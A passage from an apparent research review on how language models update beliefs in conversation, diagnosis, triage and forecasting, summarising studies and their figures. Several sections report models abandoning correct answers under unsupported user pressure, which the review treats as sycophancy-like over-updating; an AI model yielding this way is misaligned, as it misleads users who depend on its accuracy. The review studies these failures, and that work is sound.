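| o1-preview | 82% | 36% | not available | not available |

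OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so its ratios are unknown. Across all kinds of advice, o1-preview changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (18.1%) than when it was hidden (42.6%). GPT-4o overreacted so strongly to opposing advice that seeing its earlier answer did little to stop it from switching. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement, which suggests that it could not follow the advice at all.

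Both biases operate when a model sees its own answer and then receives opposing advice. For Gemma 3 12B, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer and still found a ratio of 2.0 for opposing advice. In the worked example, that ratio lowers the initial 0.80 by 34 points and the boost raises it by about 21, giving 0.67. This is close to the correct 0.63, even though both adjustments are badly wrong. In Gemma 3 27B, the two errors cancelled almost exactly on average. Such a model will be too sure of itself when a user merely repeats the question, and too easily swayed when the user's message hides its old answer and reports a disagreement.

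Asking the models to state their confidence might have given different results. Kumaran (2026) reports in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, whereas stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to it. Researchers who use stated confidence to study attachment could therefore mistake a model's readiness to commit to an answer for belief that the answer is correct.

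### When a model takes back a wrong answer

Sometimes a model's own parametric knowledge contradicts its answer. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", yet correctly say in a separate conversation that she was born elsewhere. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers of this kind from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then had each model continue writing after its answer to see whether it would retract the answer unprompted.

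The models retracted 11% to 26% of their wrong answers to questions like this one, and 1.5% to 15% when asked to name a celebrity's child. Most of their retractions were justified.

To find out why the models so rarely retracted their answers, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on unrelated questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes were poor at identifying wrong answers among the models' own, but much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. Just after writing a wrong answer, a model usually represented that answer internally as true, even though it could contradict the answer when asked separately.

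Steering the models showed that this internal belief affects retraction. When Yang and Jia shifted the activations at the last token of an answer towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers. They also took back right answers, so the shift did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A shift towards "correct" reduced retractions to almost none. Steering towards "incorrect" worked partly by making the models write more after answering. On the birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B stopped straight after its answer 74% of the time without steering, but almost never did so when steered towards "incorrect". By continuing, it could produce the birthplace that exposed the mistake.

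A low retraction rate is therefore not quite the same as under-updating. A model that stops after "Hillary Clinton" hasn't underweighted contrary evidence, because the text never mentioned her birthplace. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often write that they have made a mistake and try again.

### Answers that come too early

Long conversations give a model more chances to commit to an answer before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model may learn about the melting only at the end. If it answers before then, it will say three hours, when the correct answer is five.

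All 15 models did worse when information arrived piece by piece, by 39% on average. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The drop came mostly from inconsistency. Scores on a model's best attempts fell by only 16%, while the gap between its best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

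In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted a solution in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so some of this difference may come from differences between the problems.

Another comparison gives stronger evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in a single message, and 76.6 when the pieces arrived one at a time and a final message then repeated them all. It had every fact in both cases, but in the second its context also included its own earlier attempts. Solutions also grew longer with each attempt, which Laban and colleagues attribute to old assumptions that the models failed to remove.

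### Contextual inertia

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, use the term *contextual inertia* for a model's tendency to keep following its earlier reasoning after new information has made that reasoning obsolete. They tested for it with details that arrive gradually and with supersession, in which the user first states a wrong value and later replaces it.

Chen and colleagues selected problems that a model usually solved when it got all the information in a single message, and had GPT-4o judge why it failed in conversation. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. Final answers were also about equally similar to the preceding reply whether they were right or wrong. It is sensible to stay close to a sound reply, but the models did not move further away from unsound ones. As a remedy, the researchers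 trained models by rewarding final answers to which the original model assigned high probability when given all the information in a single message.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with a placeholder, and its accuracy on mathematics problems revealed in pieces partly recovered. They also examined real conversations continued by GPT-5.2, and a second model flagged errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in 14% of turns. In one example, a user switched to a different plotting method and the new code kept a setting from the old one. The 14% figure is weaker evidence than the placeholder result because it relies on a model's judgment of what caused an error, while the placeholder experiment removed the suspected cause.

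For the three most common types of error, Huang, Choshen and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the answers again. All 96 flagged errors disappeared, so length alone evidently did not cause them, although regenerating the answers with the original replies in place might also have removed some. Deleting replies has a drawback, because users often refer back to them. Replacing the replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better.

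The effect also appears in AI agents. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents imitate their own previous responses, and more strongly in longer contexts even when the situation is otherwise identical. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a test of systems that look up documents during a conversation. Some systems found the evidence they needed and then failed to use it across turns, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

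### Evidence and pressure

The user in these conversations supplies new facts without saying that the model's answer is wrong. When a user instead disputes the answer without giving new facts, as in "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", models often change their answer.

An objection that gives no reason is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a user objects to 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. An objection is then 1.5 times as likely if the answer is wrong, so a chatbot that was 80% confident in its answer should become 73% confident. For its confidence to fall to 50%, the user would have to be four times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. If the user questions every answer out of habit, its confidence should stay at 80%. So a model that drops a well-supported answer because of an objection alone is over-updating.

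*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured responses to pressure and to evidence separately in four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one, presented either neutrally or as the user's own opinion.

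| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a neutral note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when shown evidence. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because any wrong answer counts as giving up a right one, while a correction has to be exactly right. The questions a model first gets wrong are also probably harder. Even so, the models gave up about seven in ten right answers when a user suggested something else, which is far more than the suggestion warranted.

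Training a model to resist pressure can make it resist evidence too. On a fact-checking task, training by Ma and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B give way to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but its corrections after a neutral note also fell by 54 points. *BASIL* (2025) shows that pressure can also hide a model's tendency to update too little. A user's support for a claim usually brought such a model closer to the figure given by Bayes' rule, though only by accident, and it increased the error when a model already moved too far towards the claim.

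This behaviour is usually called *sycophancy*, but a desire to please the user may explain less of it than that name implies. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent GPT and Claude models false claims from different sources. The models adopted a claim more often when its source was described as more accurate, and credible outside sources swayed them more than the user did. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight.

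A model that rarely yields to users may be reluctant to change its answer, whoever disagrees. In a test where half the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from users and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from sources described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 gave unsupported opinions too much weight, while Opus 5 treated them almost the same as expert advice. Whether 27% is too low depends on how confident Opus 5 was in its first answers, which the adoption rates do not measure.

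## Realistic tasks: diagnosis, triage and forecasting

Doctors and forecasters also receive evidence in stages, and their mistakes can do serious harm. In studies that give models this kind of work, researchers usually don't know the correct size of each update, so they compare the model's answers with something else, such as the final diagnosis or a crowd's forecasts. This can reveal a wrong conclusion, but the cause may be an update of the wrong size, poor medical knowledge, a bad starting belief or evidence the model never saw.

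### First diagnoses that stay wrong

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case has three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the first week in hospital and long-term treatment planning. In each round, the model reads a short description, requests further information one item at a time and then gives a diagnosis. Another language model marks the diagnosis as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

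In 630 combinations of a model and a case, the model gave a diagnosis in both the first and the last round.

| First diagnosis | Final diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis wrong or partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (307) | 151 (49%) | 156 (51%) |
| Wrong or partly correct (323) | 111 (34%) | 212 (66%) |

Braitsch and colleagues write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, and infer that early errors are hard to recover from. But in their counts, 66% of wrong first diagnoses stayed wrong and 49% of correct ones stayed correct, so the rate for incorrect diagnoses was only 1.3 times as high. "Nearly twice" fits the ratio of wrong first diagnoses that stayed wrong (66%) to those the models corrected (34%).

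Even the smaller ratio comes from the difficulty of the final round and is not evidence of anchoring. Across all 630 pairs, 58% of final diagnoses were wrong or only partly correct. If the first diagnosis had no connection with the last one, 58% of wrong first diagnoses would still end up wrong and 42% of correct ones would stay correct, a ratio of 1.4.

The last column of the table is more informative. The final diagnosis was wrong or incomplete after 66% of wrong first diagnoses and 51% of correct ones, so the first diagnosis predicts the last. But differences in difficulty between cases could produce a gap this large by themselves. Suppose a model's first diagnosis has no effect on later ones, and its chance of a correct diagnosis in each round is 70% for easy cases and 30% for hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard cases, its final diagnosis will be wrong 58% of the time after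 a wrong start and 42% of the time after a correct one. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to run the last round with the model's first diagnosis hidden or replaced, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's answers about latitude.

The marking also became stricter from round to round. In one case, the models first diagnosed a myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can develop into leukaemia. They changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia when later results justified it, but received only partial credit because they left out details such as the exact subtype and risk group. Of the 29 diagnoses in that case that began as correct, 26 counted as having deteriorated. In another case, where the type of cancer was clear from the start, none of 30 did.

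Models differed widely in how often they corrected a wrong first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These numbers are small. The models that corrected themselves most often also made fewer mistakes in the first round, so general medical ability may explain much of the difference.

Many of the missing details were in test results that the models never requested, so these omissions don't show that the models gave the results too little weight. The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where several asked for just one or two items. Models that obtained more information were more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69.

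### Warning signs that don't change the decision

In an emergency department, a triage nurse talks to each new patient and assigns a level of urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models read increasingly long portions of such conversations and choose a level at five points. The first was after four turns, by which time the patient had described the main complaint. The researchers simulated 425 conversations from hospital records and had clinicians write another 50.

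When the models read a complete hospital record, their agreement with the correct levels was between 0.59 and 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large errors count more than small ones. Their agreement was lower at every point when they read conversations, and it did not improve significantly with later turns.

In a further test on 50 conversations, the models could choose when to stop reading and answer. The best of them, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The clinicians usually waited for more evidence before deciding. But the conversations contained the necessary information, and the models did not do much better even when they read to the end.

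Srirag and colleagues conclude that models extract the relevant facts from later turns but fail to integrate them. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could list warning signs from the later turns, and the two models agreed on more of them for urgent patients than for non-urgent ones. But in the four open models, the probability of the correct triage level fell as the conversation went on. Its *surprisal*, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, rose by 0.74 to 1.82, which means the probability fell to between about a half and a sixth of its earlier value.

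The argument has a gap, because the lists of warning signs came from two commercial models and the probabilities came from four others. Also, a model that ignored the later turns would keep the same probabilities throughout, but in these models the probability of the correct level fell on average. One possible reason is that all six models mostly chose levels 2 and 3. If further conversation made them more confident in those levels, the correct level would become less probable for every patient at levels 1, 4 and 5.

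The title describes the models as anchored on the main complaint, and the results of removing parts of the conversation partly support this. Removing the first four turns changed agreement at every later point, while removing a block of later turns barely changed it. However, when the researchers moved the first four turns to the end, agreement returned to its original level as soon as the models had read them. The complaint therefore mattered about as much when it came last as when it came first, which we would not expect from a primacy effect. It seems more likely that the models rely too heavily on the complaint because of its content. Order still had some influence, since shuffling all the turns changed agreement even when the models had the whole conversation.

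Turning on reasoning mode slightly helped the smallest Gemma model but none of the others. Triage, unlike the coin tests, depends more on judging how much weight to give a fast pulse or a history of heart disease than on arithmetic.

### Questions about only one illness

A doctor also chooses which evidence to collect. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a second illness. 80% of people with that illness have a particular symptom, as do 10% of people without it. If the doctor asks about the symptom, a "yes" raises the probability of the illness to 67% and a "no" lowers it to 5%. If the doctor never asks, the correct probability is still 20%, and leaving the illness out of the diagnosis is reasonable on the evidence available.

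A doctor can thus update perfectly on every answer and still miss the second illness by asking only about the first. Better questions would help that doctor, but not one who hears about the symptom and stays at 20%, because the second doctor already has the evidence and gives it no weight.

Collecting one-sided evidence leads to an updating error if the doctor treats the lack of evidence for a second illness as evidence against it. It also leads to one if a search returns mostly documents that agree with the searcher and the searcher doesn't allow for this. Agents like those Xiao and Yu tested are at risk of this second error.

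*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two failures in simulated consultations with patients who have one to four illnesses. A model may ask up to 20 questions and must then select all of the patient's illnesses from a list. None of the six models tested named the exact set in more than 10% of consultations.

The researchers created fictional patients with two equally severe illnesses and had GPT-5.6 interview each patient twice. One interview opened with symptoms of the first illness and the other with symptoms of the second. GPT-5.6 identified the illness behind the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other illness. This is better evidence of anchoring than the cancer study because each illness comes first in one of the interviews, so differences in how hard the illnesses are to diagnose cancel out.

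Another experiment compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree, a simple program that always asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. GPT-5.6 asked more questions than the tree but learned less from each. A statistical classifier then made a diagnosis from each set of answers. It identified all of a patient's illnesses less often when it used the answers to GPT-5.6's questions. Since the classifier was the same for both, the difference must come from the questions.

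GPT-5.6 also had trouble using good evidence. It still missed many illnesses when given the tree's answers or even the full patient record, from which the classifier could identify most pairs exactly. Some of this gap may reflect an unfair advantage, because the classifier was fitted to the benchmark's artificial patients and could learn how their symptoms are generated, while GPT-5.6 had only its general medical knowledge.

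The opening symptoms mattered less when they pointed to both illnesses. GPT-5.6 then found the second illness in 51% of cases, compared with 37% when the opening symptoms pointed only to the first. It named both illnesses in 32% of cases, compared with 27%.

Kesmen and colleagues suggest that the model may treat illnesses as if a patient could have only one, so that evidence for one counts against another. For illnesses that can occur together, this is often a mistake, because a positive flu test doesn't make a broken wrist less likely. The problem occurred even though the prompt instructed the model not to stop at one diagnosis. Making GPT-5.6 continue for up to 20 questions didn't solve it either. For patients with two illnesses, its list then contained 1.3 correct diagnoses on average, and the extra questions had mostly added wrong ones.

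### Revising a forecast after news

Forecasting shows updates more directly, because forecasters state probabilities and change them when news arrives. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses 1,613 pairs of questions and news items from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. A model forecasts an event as of the day the question opened, then again as of a later day, with a news item from that later day in the prompt. The researchers compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

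The three small reasoning models tested, and the ordinary models they derive from, all responded too weakly to the news. In a second condition, the reasoning models received every news item since the question opened. The table shows how often their forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's, with "no change" counted as a third direction.

| Reasoning model | Latest news item only | Full news history |
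|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 35% | 32% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 34% | 30% |

The full history was thus no more useful than the latest news item, and the two larger models did slightly worse with it, more often reporting a change when the crowd's forecast had not changed. When Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the Llama model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time with the latest item and 44% with the full history. The model was better at judging which way a forecast should move than at producing two probabilities that moved that way.

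The low scores partly reflect how the test works. Models answered in whole numbers from 1 to 10, while the crowd's forecast could move by a fraction of a percentage point, and the scoring counted even the smallest movement as a change. A model that sensibly kept its answer at 6 while the crowd went from 60% to 61% was therefore marked wrong.

The first condition also puts the models at a disadvantage because they saw only one news item, while the crowd's change reflects everything that happened since the question opened. The models should therefore often have moved less than the crowd. Providing the full history removes much of this disadvantage, so the lack of improvement is stronger evidence against the models. Even so, the crowd's change is only a substitute for the correct update, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters.

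Larger models also seem to react slowly compared with betting markets. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collected forecasts for 1,367 real events. They found that many models' probabilities matched outcomes well overall, but the models took in new information more slowly than the markets as an event approached. This fits under-updating, but the markets may simply have had better information. All the models relied on the same web searches by GPT-4o, so they could not react to news those searches missed.

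These results are the opposite of those from the chemistry tasks of Akke and colleagues, where models over-reacted to new measurements. One possible reason is that a measurement bears directly on the question, while a news item may be only loosely related to the event being forecast. The two studies also used different models and different methods of measuring their beliefs, which may explain some of the difference.

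### More articles, higher probabilities

When several articles report the same thing, a forecaster needs to know whether they have separate sources. Suppose one report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.75. Five independent reports of that strength would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.996. If four of the five merely repeat the first, the probability should stay at 0.75.

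Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, studied how the amount of news affects forecasts by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their programs search for relevant articles, summarise them and estimate the probability of an event. Across 500 questions, only 15% of the events happened. The average forecast was 20% when the search found no suitable article and 46% when it found three to five.

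Coverage can be evidence, since newspapers may write more about events that are likely to happen. But adding five articles that gave equal attention to both outcomes also raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points, when it should have stayed roughly the same.

In one of the forecasting programs, news made the model slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250 because the news raised its probabilities overall. The score improved to 0.222 when the program made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. This method prevents the number of articles alone from raising the forecast.

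Lu and Zhang also found that one-sided articles moved forecasts further when there were more of them, although each additional article had less effect than the one before. The same articles had almost the same effect whether they carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website. A careful reader would trust a publisher with a good record more, but the models forecast from short summaries, in which the publisher's name may have played little part.

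The experiments don't directly test the title's suggestion that models mistake repetition for independent confirmation. They vary the number of different articles about a subject but never compare five copies of one report with five separate investigations. The diminishing effect of additional articles could mean that the models make some allowance for overlap. The clearest evidence on pure repetition still comes from Kurfalı and Östling, who found that repeating a statement within a single document made models more likely to choose it.

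### Why accurate forecasts are not enough

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark.

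A system that forecasts this well must be good at combining evidence into a single judgement, but not necessarily at revising that judgement. Metaculus tells bot makers that its normal tournaments "do not require updating", so a bot can read all the news at once and forecast each event from scratch.

A final forecast can also be accurate because two errors cancel out. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.20, and news with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises it to 0.50. A forecaster who starts too high, at 0.33, and then updates half as much as the news warrants also ends at 0.50. Averaging a team's forecasts can hide errors too, because some bots may overreact to news that others underreact to. In the study by Igoe and colleagues, the model version with the most accurate forecasts made updates more than twice as large as the outcomes justified.

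Repeated forecasts of the same events would provide more evidence about updating, especially if the forecaster also predicted how new information would change its estimates. Suppose a model gives a drug a 60% chance of approval, and an 80% chance if a certain trial succeeds. If the trial then succeeds and nothing else changes, the model's forecast should rise to 80%. Any other figure is inconsistent with its earlier answer, whatever the trial's true likelihood ratio. Estimates like the 80% are called *conditional forecasts*. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasting among the abilities researchers still need to test in AI forecasters.

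### Opinions that shift during long tasks

Unlike forecasts, many of the opinions that users discuss with chatbots can't be checked against later events. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions, gave them a long task and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed its position on 55% of questions about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests. In tasks where its choice of action implied a position, that choice changed 41% of the time.

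Models also changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. They read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and answered survey questions on topics such as gun control and single-use plastics. Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 14%. When the models did their own research on the web, and so read mostly short extracts, no model changed more than 11% of its answers.

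Geng and colleagues tested whether specific arguments caused these changes by removing the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. With 200 sentences removed, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, the same rate as with the full texts in this smaller test. Its rate after reading progressive texts fell from 70% to 53%. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed fewer answers with one kind of text and more with the other. The researchers conclude that a text's general outlook matters more than what it says about the topic.

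If that is right, the models over-updated, because a text that contains no evidence about plastics should not change an opinion about banning them. But 200 sentences are a small part of a book, and a long argument for limited government gives reasons that apply to many policies. Good arguments should also change some opinions, so a model that never changed its answers in a debate would be making an error too. The study doesn't define how many answers should have changed. Having the models read an equally long text on an unrelated subject would at least show how many answers change without any relevant argument.

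## Evidence from inside the models and from retraining them

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model missed a piece of evidence or gave it too little weight. With open models, researchers can investigate further by blocking or replacing parts of the internal computation to see whether the answer changes, or by retraining the model to see whether the bias disappears.

### What is left of a corrected statement

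As a model processes text, it computes and stores a set of numbers for each token, called the token's *states*. *Attention* lets the model use other tokens' stored states when it processes a token, weighting some more heavily than others.

In most chatbots, attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Suppose a user writes "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model's internal states for the first sentence stay the same when it processes the second. The correction can only change how later tokens use those states.

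In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) measured how much influence the first sentence keeps after a correction. Ding wrote 200 such corrections from ten templates about meeting days, home cities, start times and so on. Each ended with a phrase like "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of "Thursday" and "Monday" as the next word. A model might favour "Thursday" simply because the word appeared recently, so in a control version the first sentence said that the dinner, not the meeting, was on Thursday. The *pull* of the old value is the log odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" after the correction, minus the same log odds in the control.

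Eight of the nine models were pulled towards the old value, by 0.56 to 2.26 nats (units of natural log odds). The exception, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from it by 2.23 nats. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, the pull was 1.88 nats, which multiplies the odds of "Thursday" by 6.6. For comparison, the household's kit should change the odds of excess lead by a factor of 3, and the laboratory's report by a factor of 9. If only those two days were possible, this pull would raise the probability of Thursday from 0.01 in the control to 0.06, or from 0.10 to 0.42.

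The old value can therefore strongly influence a model even when the model prefers the corrected value. Ding writes that eight of the models still prefer a value after its correction, but the measure supports only the weaker claim that the old value stays more likely than if nobody had stated it.

Some pull is reasonable, and only a model's pull beyond that amount is under-updating. Suppose a reader allows a small chance that the correction is a mistake. In the control, nothing favours any of the other six days, so each gets a sixth of that doubt. After a correction, Thursday should get more than a sixth, because somebody once believed it. If it gets half, its odds against Monday are three times as high as in the control, which is a pull of 1.10 however small the doubt is.

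Ding blocked attention between chosen parts of the text to find out how the old value reaches the answer. Blocking attention from the answer to the correction increased the pull in all nine models, as expected. The table shows how much of the pull remained after two other blocks. A negative figure means the pull reversed slightly.

| Model | Pull, in nats | Left when the answer can't attend to the old statement | Left when later text can't attend to it |
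|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 | 110% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.79 | 164% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.17 | 134% | −6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.26 | 208% | −3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.57 | 112% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.35 | 16% | 113% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.88 | 48% | −20% |

In the first five models, the old value can reach the answer without direct attention to the old statement, because the models' representations of the text after it, including the correction, already contain that value. In Qwen2.5-7B the value seems to come directly from the old statement, and Llama-3.1-70B appears to depend on both routes.

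In a further test, Ding replaced the stored states of the old statement with states computed when the word "Mistake" came before it, so that the model had processed the statement as already marked wrong. In the eight models with a pull towards the old value, between 72% and 108% of that pull remained, contrary to Ding's prediction.

Most of Ding's paper is about grammar, where the abandoned interpretation is easier to locate. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, until "ran" rules this out. After such a sentence, models continuing a new fragment, such as "While the nurse washed", gave more probability to wordings in which the next noun is what the nurse washed, so they were reusing the structure that "ran" had ruled out. On average, the effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the man does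 hunt the deer. Ding then replaced the models' states at "the deer" with states from a version in which a comma prevents the misreading. This removed almost all of the effect in the two largest models tested. Replacing the states at the words after "the deer" did not, which shows that the misreading survived in states the models had computed before they reached "ran".

Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than removing the wrong text. This fits the finding by Huang, Choshen and colleagues that models partly recovered when a placeholder replaced their earlier replies. It also fits the steering experiments of Li and colleagues, where new coin tosses erased most of an artificial belief in two models. That belief came from steering, so there was no text for the models to reread. However, Ding's corrections are short and formulaic, and the models had to continue them without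 any reasoning.

### A lean towards the first document

A model can also register a contradiction and still weigh the two sides unevenly. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 questions with conflicting documents and trained probes on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B to tell conflicting documents from consistent ones. For most kinds of conflict, the probes worked well from the middle layers onwards. The model's answers were much less accurate. When the documents were dated and the model had to work out which claim held at the time in question, it was right only 19.5% of the time.

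To look for a position bias, the researchers gave the model each document alone and averaged the resulting states, then gave it all the documents together. If the model used the documents evenly, the combined state should lie near the average, but in every layer it lay closer to the state produced by the first document. The summaries showed a similar bias. In tasks with about three documents each, on average, the first accounted for 69% of the documents' measured influence on the summary.

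Yang and colleagues then steered the models from the combined state towards the average while they wrote their answers.

| Type of conflict | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | GPT-OSS-20B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or conflicting reasoning | 25% → 37% | 36% → 46% |
| Misinformation | 28% → 35% | 52% → 56% |
| Claims from different dates | 20% → 39% | 63% → 64% |

The gains suggest that the lean contributes to wrong answers, but the steering may change more than the effect of position. A prompt with all the documents is longer than a prompt with one, so the direction from one state to the other could also reflect length or the number of documents. Steering towards an even mixture is also a crude correction, because a reader should not give documents equal weight when one is more reliable or more recent than another.

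### Does reading from left to right make order effects unavoidable?

One explanation for a lean towards early text starts from the rule that attention only works backwards, which engineers call a *causal mask*. The first token is available to every later token, while the last is available only to itself. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, measure this advantage by adding up the attention that each position receives. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, position $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens receives

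$$\Phi(j) = L \sum_{i=j}^{n} \frac{1}{i}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. In a text of three tokens, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 per layer, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33.

Real models don't spread attention evenly, so Wu and colleagues try to prove that earlier positions always receive more attention. But they assume, without saying so, that later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared. If instead the second of three tokens attends almost entirely to itself, and the third almost entirely to the second, then the second token receives about twice as much attention as the first. The mask gives early text more opportunities to influence later text, but a model doesn't have to use them.

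They derive three theorems from this claim. The first states that primacy is unavoidable in any causally masked model whose output depends on both the content and the position of its tokens. But they count any change in the output when the input is reversed as primacy, even a change that favours the latest evidence. The theorem also shows only that reordering some input changes the output, with no minimum size for the change, so a model that distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" already meets this standard.

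A chatbot normally processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer, so the answer can draw on all the evidence. Such a model still meets the assumptions, because the mask applies while it processes the prompt, but it need not show order effects on independent evidence. Suppose the token before the answer attends equally to each of 64 coin tosses, and each toss's state records only heads or tails. The token then receives the average, which is the proportion of heads and is the same in any order. The same model can still use word order in other sentences.

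Wu and colleagues' argument does not prove their second theorem, which states that an irrelevant number must influence any estimate that follows it. They reason that the model always gives the number some attention when processing the question, so some information about the number enters the states from which the model answers. But later layers could cancel that information before it affects the answer. Their rough estimate of the minimum influence, 3.2 nats of information for a typical model, is also impossible in their own experiment, where each question came with either a low or a high anchor. An answer can carry at most 0.69 nats about a choice between two equally likely options.

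The third theorem concerns how much computation it takes to reduce order effects by averaging. Averaging a model's answers over every possible order of the documents removes the effects completely, but five documents have 120 orders and ten have 3.6 million. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes much less computation. By the paper's formula, 25 orders bring the expected error in a probability down to 0.10 or less. The theorem does not apply to a model that has learned to ignore order, because that model needs no averaging.

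The paper's experiments are more persuasive than its proofs. Wu and colleagues placed an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences before a question and tested 12 models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. The number shifted the models' estimates more when it appeared in an earlier sentence. The mask may well contribute to this, but it can't determine the direction of order effects in general, because models with the same kind of mask gave the most weight to the latest tosses in the coin tests.

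### What training teaches about order

Training may determine whether a model favors earlier or later items, if the mask doesn't. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two versions of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. When the models had to repeat the whole list in any order, they started from the beginning. When they had to repeat only the last few words, up to seven, they recalled the latest words best. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the start and end of the list better than the middle, the pattern other researchers find in large models.

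The architecture also mattered. After training on the first task, a version of T5, which reads its input in both directions, showed no preference for the start of the list, but an older type of network that reads from left to right did. So primacy in these experiments required both reading in one direction and a task that needed the whole list. However, Salvatore and colleagues tested which words a model can recall, so their results bear more on evidence that a model misses than on evidence that it finds but weighs badly.

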